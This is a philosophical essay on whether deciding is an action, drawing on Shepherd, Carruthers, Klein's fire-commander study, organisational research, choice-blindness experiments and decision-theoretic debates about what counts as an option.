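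When Magic Johnson took his shot, he intended a hook shot, so he had a definite idea of how the movement should go and what would count as success. He had no such idea of how his earlier decision should go. Shepherd quotes Jenann Ismael, who compares deciding to trying to follow a path in the sand that your own footsteps are making. You can't stray from the path, but there is "nothing there to guide your footsteps".

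Making the intention more specific doesn't help much. Ruth may intend to decide between these two flats, but that doesn't favour either one. She may also want to decide on whichever is best, but she can want this without knowing which one that is. To find out, she has to deliberate. She can't just look up a ranking she already has, because deliberating can change her preferences.

If the woman in the bar intentionally decides to stay, she controls that decision too, even though it goes against her best judgement. So her control can't consist in sticking to that judgement either.

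Seli thinks this demand for control is too strict. Someone who works out 288 divided by 12 doesn't start with an intention to think "24". If she did, she wouldn't need to do the sum. She knows what type of answer she wants, and Seli thinks it unreasonable to ask for more. He gives the example of a person who turns on a washing machine knowing that the clothes will tumble about, but not exactly how.

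This is a good objection to the general principle, but it works less well for decisions than for sums. The intention to divide 288 by 12 determines which answer would be right, and the person can check her answer against it. But choosing either flat would equally satisfy Ruth's intention to decide where to live.

### Shepherd's dancer

Shepherd doesn't think that the control problem refutes the action view. He tries to solve it by treating deliberation as a skill.

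He begins with Dave, who is looking at a wall of milk jugs. Dave wants whole milk with his cereal, but he also wants to lose weight, and he has forgotten that he promised his wife he would stop buying whole milk. If he buys it, he will see her face when he gets home and think that he deliberated badly. Much of deliberation is a search for considerations like this promise, because people usually have more considerations than they can keep in mind at once. People can deliberate well or badly.

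Shepherd then borrows an example from Randolph Clarke. Sue is dancing to the Grateful Dead, and at one point she swivels her hips, intentionally but without having planned to. She intends to dance, and she combines movements she has practised as she attends to the music and the people around her. She adjusts her dancing if the tempo changes.

A person who deliberates also has a store of practised mental operations, such as imagining, comparing and hypothesising. Shepherd suggests that forming an intention is another. Being able to do it at will would be useful, because deliberation takes time and people often find they have to decide now. Ruth's intention to decide where to live corresponds to Sue's intention to dance, and Ruth's forming an intention to take the larger flat corresponds to Sue's swivel.

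Shepherd cites neurofeedback experiments as evidence that people control their minds in much the way they control their bodies. In these experiments, people see or hear a signal that represents their own brain activity and learn to change it.

But a general ability to form intentions doesn't explain why Ruth decides on *this* flat, which was the control problem. Shepherd explains it by appealing to attention. A person has many things in her field of view, and she can think "that fly" only if she attends to the fly. Similarly, Ruth has several plans available to her in thought. She attends to the plan of taking the larger flat, or to a reason for it, and recognises an indication that it would be appropriate to decide on that plan. Her decision gets its content from this recognition.

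Shepherd considers three ways her general intention might then produce the new one. It might turn into an intention to form the particular intention, but he doubts this because deciding seems to satisfy the old intention and start a new one. She might briefly acquire an extra intention, something like "form this intention now", but he worries that this is ad hoc. The third option, which he proposes, is that the intention to decide what to do directly generates the new intention, which takes its content from the plan she has recognised.

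On Shepherd's view, Ruth forms an intention to act, rather than merely acquiring one, if her intention to decide what to do produces it while she is attending in the right way. He accepts the unwelcome consequence that nobody can form an intention as an intentional action without some prior deliberation, but he adds that this deliberation can be extremely quick.

### Controlling what and controlling when

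Shepherd makes a good case that Ruth controls when she stops deliberating. It is less clear that he shows she controls what she decides.

The dancer does show that the first premise of the control problem is too strict. Sue swivels her hips intentionally without having formed an intention to swivel them, so an action can be intentional even if no earlier intention specified it. But a swivel takes time, so if another dancer steps in front of her, she can slow down or turn the movement into something else. Her control over the swivel consists largely in this ability. On Shepherd's view, forming an intention is momentary, so Ruth can't correct it halfway through. The neurofeedback experiments have the same limitation, because people learn to adjust their brain activity over time, while monitoring the signal.

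So if Ruth controls what she decides, her control must come from recognising, just before she decides, that the larger flat is the one to go for. But recognising this is very like judging it to be so, and Shepherd himself says it is controversial whether people directly control their judgements.

The shopper with two identical cans makes the difficulty clearer. In a footnote about such cases, Shepherd says that the agent might attend to one option and take the fact that it doesn't matter which she chooses as a sign that deciding on that one is appropriate. But that fact applies equally to the other can, so only her attention distinguishes the two. If a gleam on the left-hand can caught her eye, she controlled whether she stopped dithering but not which can she stopped at. If she turned her attention to the left-hand can on purpose, she seems to have already picked it.

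Ruth's case is stronger than the shopper's, because her recognition depends on reasons she has spent three weeks collecting. But Strawson can accept this, since his rational reflex also responds to reasons, and Wu even agrees that Ruth controlled the deliberation. So Shepherd's main addition to the passive view is that Ruth can stop deliberating at will.

Suppose Ruth's preference keeps swinging between the flats, and at nine o'clock she notices that the larger one is ahead. She can stop there or carry on thinking. Because she knows which flat is ahead and controls when she decides, she has some control over what she decides, like someone who watches a wheel turn and brakes it at the number she wants. This control may be enough to justify holding Truman responsible for what he decided, and not only for how carefully he thought about it. But people would have to be able to tell which option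 is ahead before they settle on it, and Shepherd doesn't show that they usually can.

Most of Shepherd's opponents, including Strawson, accept that people perform at least some mental actions while they deliberate. Shepherd challenges them to explain why forming an intention should not count as one, and doubts that there is a convincing reason.

### Carruthers and the crossing of a bound

Peter Carruthers thinks that neuroscience supports this view. In his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), he counts inner speech, memory search and even the spontaneous thoughts of a wandering mind as mental actions. He compares mind-wandering to strolling around an unfamiliar city, where the walker has no overall goal but each turn is still an action. Decisions are among the few exceptions. He doesn't regard them as fictions, though, and he argues that the intentions they produce are real and distinct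 from both beliefs and ordinary felt desires.

Carruthers uses the example of an experiment in which people watch a cloud of moving dots and press one key if the overall motion is to the right and another if it is to the left. He describes activity building up in two competing groups of neurons, one for each key, until one group reaches a set level, the bound. He identifies the decision with the crossing of this bound. The person doesn't control the crossing, and it has no significant duration, whereas any bodily action takes time. Carruthers concludes that the decision is "paradigmatically passive", even though it results from a competition among representations of the person's reasons.

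The point about duration seems weak. A runner takes little or no time to cross the finishing line, but she isn't passive, because she crosses it by running. Mele has always said that deciding is momentary, so he can accept that it has no duration.

The point about control is more serious, but its force depends on what the person was doing before the evidence reached the bound. The runner controls when and whether she crosses the line because she controls her running. If the build-up of evidence is also something a person does, perhaps that person controls the crossing of the bound in the same way. Carruthers notes that the level of the bound reflects a trade-off between speed and accuracy, which varies with how the experimenters present the task. So people may be able to influence how much evidence they wait for, which would give them the kind of control over stopping that Shepherd describes.

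A reader who commented on Carruthers's post asked whether the decision might be the whole build-up instead of the crossing. The build-up has a duration, so it would at least pass that test for being an action. But the same reader saw a problem, since psychologists tend to regard the build-up as the accumulation of evidence, which makes it more like deliberating than deciding. The suggestion also has an odd consequence for Ruth. If the build-up towards the larger flat was her decision to take it, she was already partway through that decision on days when she preferred the small one.

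The reader also pointed out that people in the experiment have already accepted a conditional plan to press one key if the dots go right and the other if they go left. So they seem to have settled the practical question before the dots appear, leaving only the cognitive question of which way the dots are moving. Once they have an answer, they press the key much as a driver brakes for a tricycle. Ruth had no rule that would turn a fact about the flats into a choice between them. So even if Carruthers is right about the dots, he needs a further argument that practical decisions like hers work the same way. The reader suspected that the everyday word "decision" might refer to several kinds of thing in the mind.

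### Deciding as finishing

Carruthers and Shepherd both look for an event at the end of deliberation and ask whether the agent performs it. Oral (2023), in *How to understand mental actions*, thinks this is a mistake and that Strawson is partly to blame for it. On Oral's account, philosophers assume that certain processes lead up to a separate event of deciding. Because they separate this event from everything the agent did beforehand, they find it hard to see how it could be something she does.

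Oral bases his alternative on a classification of verbs by the philosophers Zeno Vendler and Anthony Kenny. Some verbs describe activities with no built-in end, such as strolling. Others describe what Vendler called accomplishments, which take time and have a built-in end. One of Vendler's examples, which *Verbs, Times and Objects* quotes, is watching an ant carry home a dead fly, which the watcher hasn't done until the ant gets home. Vendler also recognised achievements, such as reaching a summit, which occur at a moment.

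Oral argues that deciding can be considered an accomplishment, like writing a letter. When Ruth writes a letter, she finishes it when the writing ends, without performing an extra act of having written it. Oral thinks deciding is likewise "nothing over and above deliberative processes", and is just their coming to an end. He agrees with the passive view that Ruth did nothing further on Thursday. But he still regards deciding as a mental action, because on his account it isn't a separate effect of her deliberation.

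One difficulty is that deliberation can end without a decision. The agent might let both flats to other people, or Ruth might get bored and give up. So deciding has to be the right sort of end to deliberation, presumably one where Ruth is settled on an option, and we then need to know how she becomes settled. Finishing a letter just takes more writing. But when more comparing would not settle the question, Ruth may need to do something other than compare, and a defender of the action view will say that this is deciding.

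The grammar also supports Oral only in part. We can say of Ruth's three weeks that "she was deciding where to live", and this would be true even if she had never settled on anywhere. Deciding *where* to live is in this way like other accomplishments, since someone can be writing a letter she never finishes. But "she was deciding to take the larger flat" sounds strange, while "at nine o'clock she decided to take the larger flat" sounds fine, so deciding *to* take the flat is more like reaching a summit.

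Carruthers would reject this linguistic evidence, because in *Which actions?* he dismisses linguistic analysis, along with introspection and intuitions about imaginary cases, as a bankrupt way of studying the mind. Even if linguistic analysis has some value, there is a limit to what the verbs can establish. We say that a woman "reaches" the summit whether she climbs the mountain or takes the cable car, so the verb doesn't show how she got there.

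## The view that decisions are often read into events afterwards

The action view and the passive view both assume that something happened on Ruth's Thursday evening, but disagree about whether she did it. Defenders of the construct view question that assumption because they think people often read a decision into events afterwards.

ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes a fire chief interviewed by the psychologist Gary Klein, who was studying how people decide under pressure. The chief told Klein that the interview would be short, because "I don't make decisions." He said he just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down. The story is second-hand, but the commanders in Klein's published study described their work in much the same way.

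### The fire commanders

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews from 1985 with 26 officers who averaged 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult or unusual incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then rebuilt the order of events with the officer and asked what he or she had seen and known at each stage. They collected 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires.

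The researchers began with a standard definition of decision making as selecting one option from two or more. They called any moment at which the commander could have chosen or done something else a "decision point". These moments were hard to find because the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives. When the interviewers asked what else they could have done, they usually couldn't think of anything. So the interviewers asked what a novice might be foolish enough to consider, and sometimes suggested options themselves. If this produced at least two options, they counted the moment as a decision point.

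They then sorted the points by how the commander had arrived at what he did. Often he had recognised the situation as typical and responded in the usual way. Sometimes he had compared options, and sometimes he had needed to construct a new one.

| How the commander arrived at the action | Without the pumping station fire | Pumping station fire | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 117 | 10 | 127 |
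| Compared options | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Constructed an option | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 134 | 22 | 156 |

Secondary accounts differ about whether the study covered 134 decision points or 156. In the study's table, the larger figure includes points from a fire at an oil pumping station that took a week to contain. Klein and colleagues often give the numbers for this fire separately, because the local crews had never faced anything like it. Their main finding, that commanders compared options at under 12% of the points, uses all 156. (They report 16 such points in their discussion and 18 in their table, but either number is under 12%.) Without the pumping station, the proportion falls to about 7%. Klein and colleagues kept the figure of 156 in an edited version they later published in a journal.

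ShadowBox Training uses the smaller total, in which recognition settled 117 of 134 decision points, but wrongly says that most of the remaining 17 came from the one long fire. The 134 points exclude that fire, so all 17 came from other incidents.

Klein and colleagues expected commanders under time pressure to compare just two options. They thought this hypothesis was radical, but it turned out to be too conservative. One commander arrived at a motorway overpass where a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a sign. He thought of the standard harness but rejected it because attaching it would have endangered her and his crew. He rejected a standard strap for similar reasons, couldn't find a simple way of adapting it, and then thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. He went through four possibilities in less than a minute without comparing them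 with each other.

Another commander was directing water at what he took to be the source of a house fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house grew very hot and very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The source was in the basement. He attributed his order to a "sixth sense". The researchers think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the weak effect of the water didn't fit the fires he knew.

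All this evidence depends on what officers remembered, sometimes years later, and on how the researchers interpreted it. The researchers did not formally check whether different coders would classify the same point the same way, and they offer their results more as a source of hypotheses than as firm evidence. But their method was probably biased towards finding deliberate comparison, because the interviewers looked for signs of it first and turned to other descriptions only when they found none. Even when the interviewers suggested options, the officers insisted they hadn't considered them.

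### Whether the chief was wrong about himself

The chief claimed that he followed protocol and that he didn't make decisions. The first claim seems to be wrong. Klein and colleagues looked for rules that a complete novice could safely have followed, and found none. "Leave if the floor is about to collapse" is a sound rule, but only someone with a lot of experience can tell when it applies.

His second claim holds up much better. If deciding means selecting from two or more options, he didn't decide when only one came to mind. By the researchers' own definition, then, he was right about most of his work. They counted a decision point wherever someone *could* have done otherwise, but he was describing what had gone through his mind. Anyone who counts decisions their way will find them everywhere, which is partly why estimates of how many a person makes in a day range from ten to ten thousand.

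Mele's account of deciding would divide the cases differently. The commander on the overpass settled the open question of how to hold the woman safely. On the action view, he decided to use the ladder belt, although he never compared it with anything. A commander who sends a hose through the front door of a burning house, as he has hundreds of times before, is more like the man unlocking his office. He could explain why he didn't send the hose round the back, but he had no question to settle. The chief's remark is therefore too sweeping on Mele's account, but it is closer to the truth than it sounds.

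Commanders may also have made decisions that the study didn't measure. In hindsight, Klein and colleagues thought they had concentrated too much on the moment when a commander chose what to do, and too little on how he worked out what kind of fire he was facing. The kind of fire is a question about what is the case, and answering such a question can take a difficult cognitive decision. Once a commander has decided where the fire is, he might have nothing left to decide about where to send the water.

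The finding doesn't extend to everyone. At the pumping station, the officers faced a fire outside their experience, and they argued over their options and took a whole day off from firefighting to plan. One said that "our heads were like stone". Ruth is in their position, since few people choose flats often enough to recognise the right one as a commander recognises a kitchen fire. The study is good evidence that skilled people often act without deciding, in a strict sense of the word, but we can learn little from it about people who have been going back and forth for three weeks.

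### Decisions in organisations

Researchers who study companies have argued for longer about whether the decisions they study exist. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, claim that "decision" is a construct, roughly something observers impose on what people do. According to Sminia (2005), in *Strategy formation as layered discussion*, Mintzberg and Waters objected that researchers who look for discrete moments of choice overlook that decisions don't always lead to actions and that actions may come before decisions. They wanted researchers to study what organisations do and how it changes.

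*Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) defines a decision as a commitment to action. It argues that most researchers start from an action, such as the purchase of a computer, and assume that a moment of commitment came before it. Researchers who look for such a moment usually find one, but this may be because they choose the kinds of action and organisation that leave paperwork. Bureaucracies require someone to authorise an action before anyone takes it, and the researchers come to think of decisions in the same way, as steps that must precede action.

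An executive at General Motors told an interviewer, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." He couldn't remember a committee voting. Usually somebody summed up the developing position, and the others nodded or stated their terms. According to a story told in Europe, the top managers of another large car firm hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Langley and colleagues suggest that possibly nobody had. Someone may have made a clay model of a speculative design, someone else may have seen what it would mean for the engineers, and the project may have kept growing until there was a car.

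In their example, the minutes of a board meeting record the decision to build a new factory. But the owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, when she visited the site. It may also be unclear what she and her managers committed themselves to. Some of them might see the factory as a minor question about location, and others as a large bet on a growing market.

These examples don't all support the same conclusion. If the owner made up her mind at the site, there was a decision, and the minutes give the wrong date for it. The General Motors executive may have sat through many decisions without noticing which nod completed them. The new car is the only example in which there may have been no decision of the kind people were looking for, and even there Langley and colleagues imagine thousands of smaller ones, about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising. They seem to be describing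 a large decision that observers assembled out of small ones. That claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that decisions don't exist.

They also claim that people can murder without deciding to, since the law distinguishes planned murders from unplanned ones. This confuses deciding with deliberating. A man who picks up a knife during a quarrel may not have planned anything, but he could still have decided, in a second or two, to use it.

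Langley and colleagues' best example is a father and his daughter Lisa furnishing a new apartment. Lisa has announced that the colour scheme will be black, but they find nothing they like at IKEA. Then she sees a black stool and says how good it would look against the white counter. Within an hour they have picked out a table, chairs, cutlery, a rug and baskets, mostly in black and white. Langley and colleagues think there was a commitment soon after Lisa saw the stool, but they ask what it was a commitment to. It could have been to buy the stools, to get on with furnishing the apartment, to do it in black and white, or even to live differently. The shop had run out of the stools, so a researcher who checked the receipt would have found no record of them.

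Here it is easy to say when the event happened but hard to say what anyone decided. The same could be true of Ruth. On Thursday she decided on the larger flat, but it may be unclear whether she also decided to commute or to stay in her job. A year later she might say that this was when she decided to stay in her job, and it might be hard to tell whether she was reporting a decision she had made then or reading one into the event afterwards.

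### The replies

Andrew Pettigrew and Richard Butler both replied to Mintzberg and Waters in 1990. Pettigrew largely agreed with them and, according to Sminia, also preferred to study actions and change. He had argued earlier that a company's strategy emerges from politics and culture, although people often express it in rational terms. If so, a tidy record of options and reasons may be a poor guide to how a company came to change.

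Butler defended the study of choice. He thought that decisions are undoubtedly an important part of organisational life, and warned against rejecting what is useful in the idea along with what is wrong with it. This seems right, since boards do vote and people do sign things, but it is hard to know how much is settled at those moments.

Sminia's own fieldwork gives a good example. He spent eight months with the senior managers of a Dutch construction company, which he calls the Boulden Group. They had adopted a strategic plan at the end of 1989 and abandoned it at a retreat in February 1991. Butler could point to the retreat as a decision with a date. But Sminia reports that by then the managers had gradually come to feel that abandoning the plan was inevitable. They had hardly ever debated it openly, though they had argued about other matters that had implications for the plan, and well-informed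 people could tell from the outcomes where the company was heading. So something did happen at the retreat, but the managers may have been acknowledging that the plan was over more than deciding to end it.

Other writers kept the concept of a decision without claiming that there is always an event behind it. Laroche (1995), in *From Decision to Action in Organizations*, argues that decisions are best seen as "social representations", or shared ways of making sense of what happens. People in organisations think in terms of decisions, and this affects what they do, so any explanation of their behaviour has to include decisions. Hendry (2000), in *Strategic Decision Making, Discourse, And Strategy As Social Practice*, similarly treats strategic decisions as part of how managers talk about and record their choices. A manager who hears that the company has decided to leave a market will stop hiring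 there, even if nobody can say when the company decided.

Chia (1994) goes further in *The Concept of Decision*. He thinks that those who want to replace "decision" with "action" or "change" have missed something more basic. He sees deciding as making countless small cuts in the flow of experience, which break it up into things people can make sense of. On this view, dividing experience into events is already deciding, so people don't first have events and then find decisions in them. This is an interesting idea, but if every division of experience is a decision, then Ruth was deciding all day every day, and we still need to explain what was different about Thursday evening.

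### Ryle's regress and Dennett's arrival

Some philosophers have been just as suspicious of the decisive moments that people find in their own minds, so the suspicion isn't limited to companies, where decisions involve many people.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacks the theory that an action is voluntary because an inner act of will, or "volition", causes it. On this theory, a man pulls a trigger voluntarily because he first willed to pull it. Ryle asks whether the willing was itself voluntary. If it was, then an earlier act of will must have caused it, and so on, in the kind of regress that Holton answers. If it wasn't, it is hard to see how it could make pulling the trigger voluntary. Ryle adds that people never describe their lives in terms of volitions, for example by reporting how many they performed before lunch or how difficult they were.

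Holton's reply also works here, since defenders of the action view needn't think that *every* voluntary act comes from an act of will. Ryle distinguished volitions from making up one's mind, which he regarded as familiar. He noted that most voluntary actions don't follow a period of indecision, and that people sometimes resolve to do something and then fail to do it.

So Ryle removed one reason for assuming that such an act must lie behind everything people do on purpose, but he didn't show that Ruth performed no such act on Thursday. The researchers whom Langley and colleagues criticise made a similar assumption about companies when they reasoned that any firm that had done something must have decided to do it.

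Daniel Dennett points out in *Elbow Room* (1984) that people have to wait to see how they are going to decide, even though decisions can seem to be the most voluntary things they do. When a decision comes, he writes, "we do not witness it being made; we witness its arrival." He warns that this can lead people to the strange idea that their decisions are really made somewhere deeper inside them, where they can't get at the process.

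Read literally, Dennett's remark fits the passive view better than the construct view, because a decision has to happen in order to arrive. But it indirectly supports the construct view. If Ruth saw only the decision's arrival, her account of how she made it is at least partly a reconstruction. She knows that she had been thinking about the commute and then found herself settled, but she may have supplied the connection between the two herself. This raises the question of how good people are at noticing when such a reconstruction is false.

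### Choice blindness

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues tested this with a card trick in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, participants pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. Participants picked it up and, on some trials, explained their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a hidden duplicate to hand over the rejected face instead.

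Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of the switched trials. Including every case in which someone claimed afterwards to have been suspicious raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked, but the similarity of the two faces made no clear difference. The researchers called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

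People gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and these were about as confident and detailed as the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

Choosing between faces on cards matters little to most people, so the team tested other choices. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues set up a supermarket stall and asked 180 shoppers to choose between two jams and between two teas. The jars had a compartment at each end, and the experimenters secretly turned them over before the shoppers sampled their choice again. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*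 (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed the wording of some moral statements after people had rated them. Of the 160 participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

A mistaken belief about a past choice can also affect later choices. In another experiment with faces, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) asked people to choose again between the same pairs, and those who had accepted a switch became more likely to pick the face they had wrongly been told they preferred. Laroche argues that in organisations, too, people's belief that a decision was made influences what they do next, whether or not one was made.

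### What faulty reports can show

These experiments are good evidence that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. They don't support the view that people also invent the choices they did make, and in one way they count against it. The researchers could tell that a participant was wrong only because they had seen him point to the other face, which was a real choice that his report misdescribed.

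A defender of the construct view could fairly answer that pointing at a card isn't the kind of event Mele and Carruthers are arguing about. The participant took one of two options, but nothing in the experiment shows that he formed an intention in a separate act, or at a separate moment, before his finger moved. The task was also rather unlike Ruth's, because saying which face is more attractive is closer to deciding what is the case than to deciding what to do.

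Being wrong about *why* you chose something is also different from being wrong about *whether* you chose. Someone may misjudge his own motives and still remember that he was undecided at nine o'clock and had decided by ten. Klein and colleagues relied on a similar distinction when they defended their interviews against Nisbett and Wilson, who had argued from laboratory experiments that people have little insight into the causes of their behaviour. Klein and colleagues replied that people who sometimes misreport their mental processes need not always do so. They had asked commanders to recreate what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than simply asking them why they did things.

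Faulty reports about decisions do not show that no decisions were made. Witnesses to a real car crash often get the speed, the colours and the order of events wrong.

The comparison is imperfect because a crash leaves dented cars, whereas the main evidence for many decisions is what people say about them. If those reports are unreliable, Ruth's statement that she decided on Thursday is weaker evidence that she did. But the fire chief's statement that he doesn't make decisions is also a report about his own mind, so it would be weaker evidence for the construct view too.

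Evidence that doesn't depend on looking back would help. If Ruth had told a friend on Thursday night that she was going to take the larger flat and would write to the agent in the morning, and had then done so, this would show that she was settled before she acted and didn't read the intention into events afterwards. It wouldn't prove that there was a moment of deciding, because she might have become settled gradually. The fire commanders seldom left such evidence, because they usually gave the order as soon as they saw what was needed.

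## What decision theory treats as a decision

Decision theorists treat Ruth's decision as her taking the larger flat, so they can leave open what happened in her head on Thursday evening. They work out which option a person ought rationally to take, given what she believes and wants. They have symbols for her options, for how likely she thinks various outcomes are, and for how much she would like them, but not for her act of deciding.

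### Ranking two bottles of wine

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. You are going to a dinner party and can bring one bottle of wine. Your hosts will serve chicken or beef, and you can't ask which. White goes with chicken and red with beef. You think there is a 0.6 chance of chicken. Bringing the right wine is worth 10 to you and the wrong one is worth 0. Theorists call these values utilities.

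To find the expected utility of an option, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability if you take that option, and add up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

EU(white) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

EU(red) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So you ought to bring white. Mullen counts you as choosing white when you bring it, not when you decide or intend to. In this sense, Ruth chose the larger flat on Friday at the earliest, when she wrote to the agent, and not on Thursday.

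The "A" in the formula stands for an act, but theorists disagree about what an act is. The statistician Leonard Savage treated an act as a function from states to outcomes, where a state is a way the world might be, for all the agent knows. Bringing white wine is the function that assigns the right wine to chicken and the wrong wine to beef. Any such function counts as an act, even if nobody could perform it. With two states and two outcomes there are four functions, and the best of them assigns the right wine to both chicken and beef, though no single bottle can do that. Mullen points out that many of Savage's acts are not options in any ordinary sense.

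Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition, such as "I bring white wine", that is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases" (quoted in Hedden 2012, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*). But his formula gives an expected utility to every proposition, including ones that nobody can now make true. Hedden's example is the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. It has a very high expected utility, but it would be absurd to tell anyone to bring it about.

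Theorists also use choice functions, which take a set of available options and return the acceptable ones. For the dinner party, C({red, white}) = {white}. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls the returned options "admissible" and thinks principles of rational choice must at least sometimes rule something out. For the shopper with two identical cans, C({left, right}) = {left, right}. She goes home with one can, but the function doesn't represent her taking that one rather than the other.

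### Why theorists can leave deciding out

Decision theorists have a good reason for this silence. They want to know which options are worth taking, and they can work this out without knowing how someone comes to take one. White is the better bottle whether you spent an hour choosing it or picked it up without thinking. Similarly, logicians can work out which conclusions follow from which premises without knowing how anyone comes to draw a conclusion.

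The silence also lets theorists assess Ruth's choice without settling whether the action view or the passive view is right. They can assess the fire commanders' orders too. In the applied field of decision analysis, Ronald Howard defines a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, which is similarly neutral about what goes on in the mind.

However, the theory can't rank options until someone has listed them and assigned probabilities. It is hard to do either without taking a view about what deciding is.

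### What counts as an option

In a casino, the rules fix which bets you can place. Elsewhere, theorists usually assume a list of options, and according to *Options as mentalia* (2026), there is little philosophical work on where such lists come from.

Hedden argues against the obvious suggestion that a person's options are the things she is able to do. In his example, a hiker named Jane comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and this would be best, because she could continue her hike without a detour. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, so she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden thinks it would be wrong to say that she ought to ford it. The formula goes wrong because fording the creek includes reaching the other side, so it gives no weight to the possibility that worries her, which is that she tries and gets swept away.

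Hedden attributes the suggestion he attacks to Jeffrey and to David Lewis. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this is a mistake, and he is supported by a later remark of Jeffrey's, which Hedden also quotes, that an option is roughly a sentence that the agent "can be sure is true, if he wishes it to be true". Jane can't be sure that she will ford the creek, so fording it isn't one of her options in this sense. Lewis's definition, on which a person's options are the most detailed propositions she can make true at will, has a different problem. Schwarz objects in *What are our options?* that if she can make it true that she raises her hand, she can also make it true that she raises her hand *and* Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so her options would include facts about Roman history.

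If Jane's options are the things she *believes* she can do, one of them might be impossible for her, and Hedden thinks it can't be true that she ought to do the impossible. If they are instead the things she *knows* she can do, she can have different options from a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires. Suppose both women are confident they can ford their creeks, but only Jane is right. Fording is then an option for Jane but not for her twin, though neither could tell which of the two she was. But Hedden thinks that what a person rationally ought to do should depend only on her own state of mind.

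His solution is that options are decisions. Jane may or may not be able to ford the creek, but she can decide to ford it, or at least decide to try. The theory can then take account of what would happen if she made that decision and failed.

Hedden thinks the decisions a person can make depend only on what is in her mind. He illustrates this with Michael Bratman's view that you can decide to do anything unless you believe your decision would be ineffective. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone promises you a large sum if you decide now to have a drink later that would make you ill for a while. You can keep the money even if you never have the drink. It seems that you can't make this decision and win the money, because you know you would change your mind once you had been paid.

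Hedden also thinks that his view deals better with cases where deciding itself has bad consequences. Suppose you want to skip church tomorrow, and believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away but not people who oversleep. If staying at home is itself an option, its expected utility depends partly on how likely you are to stay at home by accident. If you are a heavy enough sleeper, it could then be true that you ought to stay at home. Hedden thinks this is the wrong result, because staying at home looks good only if you assume that you won't decide to do it. On his view, you should evaluate *deciding* to stay at home, which you expect God to punish.

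Hedden's proposal gives deciding a place in decision theory, but only as one of the options that theorists rank. They can calculate the expected utility of deciding on white, as they did for bringing white, without explaining how anyone comes to make that decision. The proposal also makes the theory less neutral. An option has to be something the agent can bring about, so Hedden needs decisions to be under the agent's control in some sense. Carruthers denies that people control the event he identifies with a decision. If he is right, deciding to ford the creek is a strange thing to list among Jane's options.

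### A task you may not finish

What we put on the list of options makes a practical difference. Suppose someone offers you a task. Accepting is worth 10 if you finish it and -20 if you don't, because people will be relying on you. Refusing is worth 0. You are able to finish, but you tend to put things off, so you think there is only a 0.3 chance that you would.

| Possible course | Worth |
|---|---|
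| Accept and finish | 10 |
| Accept and don't finish | -20 |
| Refuse | 0 |
| Decide to accept, with a 0.3 chance of finishing | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (-20) = -11 |

If your options are the three courses at the top, you ought to accept and finish. If your options are just to accept or refuse, you ought to refuse, because 0 is better than -11. But you can't do both. Philosophers discuss this problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to write something and expects he would never get round to it.

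Hedden replies that your only present options are decisions, so accepting and finishing is not one of them, even though you are able to do it. The decision to accept is worth -11, so you should decide to refuse. Deciding to accept *and finish* would be no better if it left you just as likely to put the work off.

This may seem too lenient, since it excuses you from a worthwhile task because of your own bad habits. Hedden answers that you have not made the wrong decision given what you believe, though you may still be criticized for being weak-willed, or for believing on poor evidence that you are.

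The example also shows why it is hard to leave deciding out. The 0.3 measures how well your decisions control what you do later. If you could decide so firmly that your chance of finishing rose above two thirds, accepting would have a positive expected utility and you should accept. To estimate that chance, you need to know what effect your decision would have, and the theory gives no way to work this out.

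### The reply that options are outward acts

Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that a person's options can't depend only on her state of mind. Suppose a man with savings seems able to decide to invest them, to buy lottery tickets or to jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would interfere with his brain if he were about to decide on the woodchipper. So he can't make that decision, but this is because of the angel rather than anything in his mind.

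Hedden had discussed similar cases and claimed that the demands of rationality don't apply to someone under this kind of surveillance. Koon objects that the man should still have invested, and that we can fairly criticise him if he buys lottery tickets. Hedden later limited the exemption to people who would be stopped from choosing the option that seems best to them. Koon replies that even if an imp would stop the man from investing, he would still be irrational if he jumped into the woodchipper instead of buying the tickets.

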